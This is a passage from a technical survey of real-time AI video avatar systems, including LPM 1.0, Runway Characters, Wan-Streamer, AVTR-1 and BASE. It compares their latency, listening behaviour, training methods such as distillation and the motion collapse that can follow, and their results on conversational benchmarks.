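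miHoYo itself continued to invest in AI characters. On 13 July one of its subsidiaries released *BSide: Olivia Lin*, a free AI companion program. Liu had said in May that miHoYo might spend up to 100 billion yuan on AI over three years, and that if it failed, they could think of it as setting off one big firework. Cai still owns 41% of miHoYo, but no miHoYo product is known to use LPM 1.0.

### Runway sells a character made from one image

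Less than a month after LPM 1.0 appeared, Runway described a comparable system that customers could already use. *Building Runway Characters* (Runway, 2026), dated 4 May, explains how the system animates a person, cartoon or creature from a single image at 720p and 24 frames per second. Customers can give the character a voice, reference documents, and access to their webcam or shared screen. They can also add it to Zoom, Google Meet or Teams calls.

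The system has to produce a group of four frames every 167 milliseconds. For each group, the diffusion transformer takes 151 milliseconds and the decoder takes 119. The system keeps up because the two work at the same time on different groups, as in Online LPM.

Runway's engineers measured 1.75 seconds between the end of the user's speech and the start of the character's reply. The voice agent, which works out and speaks the answer, took 1,185 milliseconds of this, and the video took 567. The network round trip adds about 400 milliseconds, so the user would wait around 2.15 seconds.

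If Online LPM used a voice agent that took the same 1.185 seconds, its 1.58 seconds of video processing would bring the total to about 2.8 seconds before network delay. An important reason for the difference is that Runway generates four frames at a time, while Online LPM generates a second of video at a time.

The comparison leaves out listening. Runway describes lip-syncing, expressions and head movement, but doesn't say how the character behaves while the user is talking. The camera lets a Runway character see what the user shows it, but this doesn't mean it nods or smiles at the right moment.

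### Wan-Streamer replaces the chain with one model

In LPM 1.0, a voice system decides what the character says, and the video model generates how it looks. Anuttacon had used an earlier model from Alibaba's Wan Team as its starting point, and in June 2026 that team combined both jobs in one model. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026) describes a single transformer that takes in the user's text, voice and camera video and generates the character's words, voice and picture.

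The developers started from a language model and first trained it on separate tasks, such as understanding video, recognising speech and generating sound. They then trained it on recordings of two-way conversations, with both people's sound and video on one timeline, so it could learn when people pause, interrupt, give way and carry on. Finally, they distilled it into a faster version and trained that version on its own output, much as Anuttacon had trained Online LPM.

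| Step | LPM 1.0 with a voice system | Wan-Streamer v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the user | The voice system and LPM 1.0 both receive the sound; LPM 1.0 receives no camera video | One model receives sound, text and camera video |
| Choosing when to speak and what to say | Voice system | The same model |
| Generating the voice | Voice system | The same model, together with the picture |
| Generating the picture | Two 17-billion-parameter networks and a decoder, one second at a time | The same model, 160 milliseconds at a time |
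| Matching voice and picture | Software aligns two streams | The model generates both from the same context |

A unit of 160 milliseconds is four frames at 25 frames per second. The developers divide the work between two GPUs, which they call the thinker and the performer, to generate each unit in time. The thinker processes the user's latest 160 milliseconds of sound and video, updates the record of the conversation and sends the new part to the performer. The performer removes noise from the next piece of sound and video. Meanwhile, the thinker decodes the piece the performer has just finished and sends it to the user.

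Wan-Streamer takes about 200 milliseconds to get from a unit of input to the corresponding unit of output. Its developers add 350 milliseconds for the network, for a total of 550 milliseconds. Online LPM takes 1.58 seconds for the equivalent path without the network, about eight times as long.

The gap in seconds is wider when the wait for input is included. If a user starts laughing at the beginning of a unit, Wan-Streamer could respond after about 0.36 seconds (0.16 to collect the sound and 0.20 to process it). The same calculation gives 2.6 seconds for Online LPM.

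However, the developers don't report what Runway measured, the time from the end of a question to the first word of the answer. That time differs from the 200 milliseconds because the model also has to determine whether the user has finished, so the output that corresponds to the last word of a question may still show a silent, attentive face.

A single model could also avoid the contradictions between reaction and reply that LPM 1.0's design allows, because the same network produces both and training can make them agree. It can react to a silent smile or a raised hand, which LPM 1.0 can't detect from sound.

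The developers give much less evidence for quality than for speed. They describe natural listening, idle movement and interruptions, but publish no ratings, lip-sync scores or comparisons with other characters. The output is only 192 lines high, and a 480p picture with the same proportions has 6.25 times as many pixels. The developers call scaling up straightforward, but a larger picture normally requires more tokens within the same 160 milliseconds. They also keep the full conversation history in the model's context, whereas Online LPM keeps about five seconds. They don't show how this works over 45 minutes.

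Combining everything in one network also makes the voice harder to replace. A company using LPM 1.0's design could switch to a better voice system without retraining the video model, whereas Wan-Streamer generates the voice and the face with the same network. *BASE*, the project on 3D avatar movement, supports keeping them separate, noting that new dialogue models arrive every few months and that commercial voice services often supply only sound, with no access to the model behind it.

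They tested whether using sound alone makes the movement worse. Their system came almost as close to real human movement as MIBURI, which reads the internal data of one particular voice model (a distance of 0.342 against 0.333). Viewers preferred its body movement to MIBURI's in 82% of comparisons. This is good evidence that an avatar can gesture naturally without access to the voice model's internal data. This comparison doesn't cover listening, where the meaning of the user's words matters more.

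### Why fast avatars lose movement

*DynaForcing*, a study from August 2026, offers a possible explanation for Online LPM's weaker movement when listening. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what they call dynamic collapse, in which a distilled model makes sharp, attractive video of a character that hardly moves. Yubo Huang, the first author, had also led the work on Live Avatar.

They trained a video model with Self Forcing, in which the model learns from its own output. Over 8,000 training steps, its score for movement fell from 0.80 to zero while its scores for picture quality rose, so a developer who checked only picture quality would have thought training was going well. An audio-driven avatar followed a similar pattern, with lip-syncing and variety of expression peaking early and then declining.

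Part of the problem lies in how distribution matching compares the fast student with its slower teacher. It tries to reduce a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

penalty = average of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

The average covers only videos that the student makes. Suppose half of the teacher's listeners sit still and half smile. If the student's listeners always sit still, the penalty is ln(1 / 0.5), or about 0.69. If the student sometimes makes a video that the teacher never would, such as a face with three eyes, that video has zero probability under the teacher and the penalty is infinite. The student is therefore penalized much less for leaving out the smiles than for attempting them and making such a mistake.

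Once the student makes only still faces, training compares the two models only on still faces, where they largely agree, so it does little to push the student back toward smiling. Generating video in sequence makes this worse because each still chunk becomes the starting point for the next. CausVid, which trains on noisy real frames instead of the model's own history, kept a movement score of around 0.43 in the same study.

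Huang and colleagues made three changes to the training:

- They started some of the practice videos from real footage with noise added, which preserves traces of real movement.
- They gave more weight to videos with good lip-syncing and varied expressions.
- They altered the pose, background or lighting of the reference pictures, so that the model couldn't do well by copying them.

Together, these changes raised the movement score from 0.31 to 0.73 and the lip-sync score from 7.03 to 7.68. The resulting system generates 45.2 frames per second.

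Online LPM's third training stage also combines distribution matching with practice on the model's own output, so it could have the same weakness. Listening is especially vulnerable because a still face is a plausible response to almost any sentence, whereas a still mouth during speech contradicts the sound. This would fit Anuttacon's results, in which the live model moved worse than the offline one when listening but better when speaking.

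The link remains an inference, because the study concerns speaking avatars and doesn't test LPM 1.0. The better speaking movement also shows that Online LPM didn't suffer a general collapse. The same remedy might not work for listening. Rewarding varied expressions would discourage a frozen face, but it would also reward random grimacing. A better reward would have to measure whether the expression fits what the user has just said.

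### AVTR-1 moves a face with 153 million parameters

*AVTR-1*, published in September by the company Avaturn, uses a motion model with 153 million parameters, less than a hundredth of LPM 1.0's 17 billion. The model can be this small because it generates only movement, and a separate program renders the picture.

For each frame, the model produces 42 numbers, three for the rotation of the head and 39 for the brows, eyes and mouth. At 25 frames per second, that makes 1,050 numbers for each second of video, compared with roughly 600,000 in a typical video latent. A renderer based on LivePortrait, a program for animating portraits, then applies the movement to the original picture. The software that converts sound into input for the motion model is about twice as large as the motion model.

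Like VASA-1, the model takes the character's appearance from the same picture every time. This limits drift, but it also means the character can't pick up a cup, turn around or gesture with its hands. The model also keeps the head's size and position in the frame fixed, so the character can't lean toward the user.

AVTR-1 generates movement in chunks of five frames, or a fifth of a second, and runs live on consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre chips. Its developers published the model, the renderer and the software for running a live session, so anyone with suitable hardware can test it. They kept the training footage private. It consists of 926 hours of unscripted conversation with both faces clearly visible, selected from 34,219 candidate videos.

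They also developed a test that could have helped Anuttacon, the Reference-Based Directed Granger Gain. A generated listener can nod pleasantly at regular intervals without responding to anyone, and most scores for natural movement don't detect this. The test predicts the listener's movement from the listener's earlier movement and the speaker's visible movement, then adds the speaker's voice and measures how much the prediction improves. A reliable improvement means the listener's movement depends on what the speaker is saying or how it sounds.

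The test found this dependence in recordings of real listeners and in every two-person system the developers evaluated. It found none in models that receive only their own character's voice, or when the developers paired listeners with the wrong speakers. Passing the test doesn't show that a reaction is appropriate, since a character that smiled at every sad story would also be reacting to the speaker's voice. But a pass would be better evidence about LPM 1.0's listening than its perfect score for matching the sound.

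### Joint sound and video, and better open models

Another way to simplify the chain is to generate the voice and picture together but leave the conversation to a language model. In August, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omni-LiveAvatar* with a model that turns a written description and script into a talking character with sound. They distilled it from LTX-2, a 19-billion-parameter model that generates 0.6 frames per second. Their version generates about 22 frames per second on one H200 and can continue for around a minute. They published the code.

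The model works on several one-second blocks at once, with less noise in the earlier ones. While it finishes one block, it can already use a rough version of the next, including its sound, so the lips can start moving into position for a word in the next block. Online LPM can't do this. The model can look ahead because the script already exists, so the method doesn't help with listening, where nobody knows what the user will say next.

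Open offline models also improved. *LongCat-Video-Avatar*, from the Chinese company Meituan, builds long videos from overlapping clips, much like Base LPM. According to the *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (November 2026), it takes eight denoising steps per clip instead of 50 and can make videos longer than ten minutes.

LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6's developers compared six models on 508 pairs of pictures and recordings and collected 33,051 votes. Their open model came second to ByteDance's closed OmniHuman-2.0, which won 75.3% of the direct comparisons between the two. LongCat beat the commercial service HeyGen, as well as OmniHuman-1.5 and KlingAvatar 2.0, the two offline models that Anuttacon had compared with Base LPM. Those two shared rivals allow an indirect comparison between LongCat and Base LPM, if a tie counts as half a win.

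| Opponent | LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6, in Meituan's test | Base LPM, on LPM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| KlingAvatar 2.0 | 76.6% | 70% |
| OmniHuman-1.5 | 73.5% | 58% |

The figures for Base LPM are calculated from Anuttacon's published results. Comparing the two sets of figures can't establish which model is better, because the two companies used different characters, recordings and raters, and each tested its own model. The figures suggest that by November an open model could achieve a lead similar to Base LPM's in April, at least for speaking.

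Kuaishou had found its own KlingAvatar 2.0 clearly better than OmniHuman-1.5, while Anuttacon's results had OmniHuman-1.5 ahead. Meituan's raters put OmniHuman-1.5 slightly ahead, by a margin equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons.

LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 is weaker with animated characters, which are important to some of LPM 1.0's main intended uses. On a five-point scale for how human the characters seemed, realistic ones averaged 3.44 and animated ones 2.11, slightly below the previous version's 2.25 for animated characters. The developers suggest that animated characters scored low because there were too few long animated videos to train on.

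### What happens in real conversations

Most of these tests ask people to judge finished videos. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how AI systems behave during a conversation, using 237 extracts from real two-person video calls. Each extract centres on an event such as a laugh, an interruption or a nod. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, streamed one person's side of the call to an AI system and recorded its response.

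They found no publicly available system that could take in and produce sound and video at the same time, so they connected Google's Gemini 2.5 voice model to each of two commercial avatars, Anam and Keyframe. An AI judge used transcripts and written descriptions of the video to score both the avatars and the people in the original calls from 0 to 5.

| Measure | People | Gemini with Anam | Gemini with Keyframe |
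|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth conversation | 4.42 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| Matching the user's mood | 4.14 | 3.21 | 2.60 |
| Suitable nonverbal cues | 3.18 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| Events with the expected timing | 78% | 44% | 31% |
| Median delay | 0.90 seconds | 2.84 seconds | 3.52 seconds |

The avatars did worst on nonverbal cues. Mazumdar and colleagues explain that these avatars move in response to their own speech, so nothing makes them nod while the user is talking. Even real people scored only 3.18, which suggests the judge missed some suitable reactions or was too strict. The gap between people and avatars is therefore more informative than either score alone.

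The researchers conclude that this kind of chain can't produce proper listening behaviour, and recommend either a single model or an avatar that can move independently of its own speech. LPM 1.0 is the second kind, because the user's voice drives its reactions directly. This addresses their main objection, but a smile that arrives 2.6 seconds after a laugh begins may be as badly timed as the ones in the test.

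Giving a voice model a camera doesn't necessarily help it respond to a user's nonverbal cues. In a separate test of this skill, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 2.84 with sound and video and 3.03 with sound alone, while people scored 4.20. Some models told users what they looked like instead of continuing the conversation.

*BASE* measured how long users wait for an answer, from the end of their speech to the first frame with sound, using ten spoken questions with each of five voice systems. The median wait ranged from 1.31 to 2.97 seconds, depending on the voice system. Nearly all of the difference came from the voice systems, since the avatar software added only about 0.75 seconds with the two systems that produced sound in the smallest pieces.

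BASE probably responds to interruptions much faster than Online LPM. It cancels the reply 0.28 seconds after the user starts to speak, while Online LPM's reported timings imply that its character would continue for roughly 1.6 to 2.6 seconds. BASE can stop quickly because it animates a 3D figure, which it can blend from any pose into a resting one without generating new video. Its listening is more basic than Online LPM's. The character adopts a listening posture 0.15 seconds after the user starts to speak, but its behaviour doesn't yet depend on what the user says.

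*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether avatars respond to what users imply. Its November 2026 preview covers nine systems and 216 clips of people talking. In one clip, a man describing his distress about quitting his job says "I'm dead", and the Tavus character asks whether he is joking. On a scale from −3 to +3, all nine systems scored between 1.01 and 2.03 for the quality of their replies, but every one averaged below zero for responding to needs that users expressed through their faces, gaze, head movements and gestures. An AI judge gave these scores, and inferring what someone really wants is partly subjective. Still, the consistent pattern suggests that a pleasant, natural-looking reply can hide a failure to understand the user.

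### Comparing the systems

The table compares the live systems, along with the avatars in the VideoFDB test. "Listening" means the character reacts visibly while the user is still talking.

| System | Reported delay | Frames per second | Hardware | Access | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online LPM | 1.58 seconds from a complete chunk of sound to video (calculated) | 24 | GPUs not named | None | Yes, from the user's voice |
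| Runway Characters | 1.75 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the reply, without network | 24 | Several GPUs, not named | Commercial service | Not reported |
| Wan-Streamer v0.1 | 0.20 seconds from input to matching output; 0.55 with network | 25 | Two GPUs, not named | No release announced in its report | Yes, from voice and camera |
| AVTR-1 | Depends partly on the voice system | 25 | Data-centre or consumer GPU | Open model and software | Yes, from the user's voice |
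| Omni-LiveAvatar | No conversational delay, since it starts from text | About 22 | One H200 | Published code | No |
| BASE | 1.31–2.97 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the reply | 30 | Two RTX 5090s | No release announced in its paper | Yes, but unrelated to what the user says |
| Gemini with Anam or Keyframe | 2.84–3.52 seconds to respond to an event | Not reported | Cloud services | Commercial services | No |

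The delays can't all be ranked against each other. Runway's and BASE's figures include the time a voice system needs to produce an answer, but Online LPM's does not. Wan-Streamer's figure covers the whole model, but the timing may stop at a silent frame. BASE's and Runway's figures measure nearly the same thing, although BASE animates a 3D character and Runway generates a picture.

*StreamEval* (2026) provides a better basis for comparison, a common test covering 38 models for avatars, virtual worlds and live video editing. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Nvidia and several other institutions published it in October. In the avatar tests, sessions last from 15 seconds to five minutes, and characters must answer questions or carry out requests such as raising the right hand. The models include Runway Characters, AVTR-1, Avatar-Forever and SoulX-FlashTalk.

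Vidu S2 Avatar had the best scores for dialogue and for performing requested actions overall. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Vidu S2 lets users replace reference images while the video is running. That could make it easier to change a character's clothes during a conversation, which may be difficult for Online LPM. StreamEval's developers found that avatars with good picture quality and a stable face often carried out requests poorly, which was also one of LPM 1.0's weaknesses.

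LPM 1.0 isn't among the 38 models, and nobody outside Anuttacon is known to have used LPM-Bench. Alibaba's *Wan-Streamer v0.1* lists LPM 1.0 in a comparison of running speeds but gives no figure for its delay, which it notes depends on the external voice system. Alibaba's developers took their description of LPM 1.0 from Anuttacon's report and didn't run the model.
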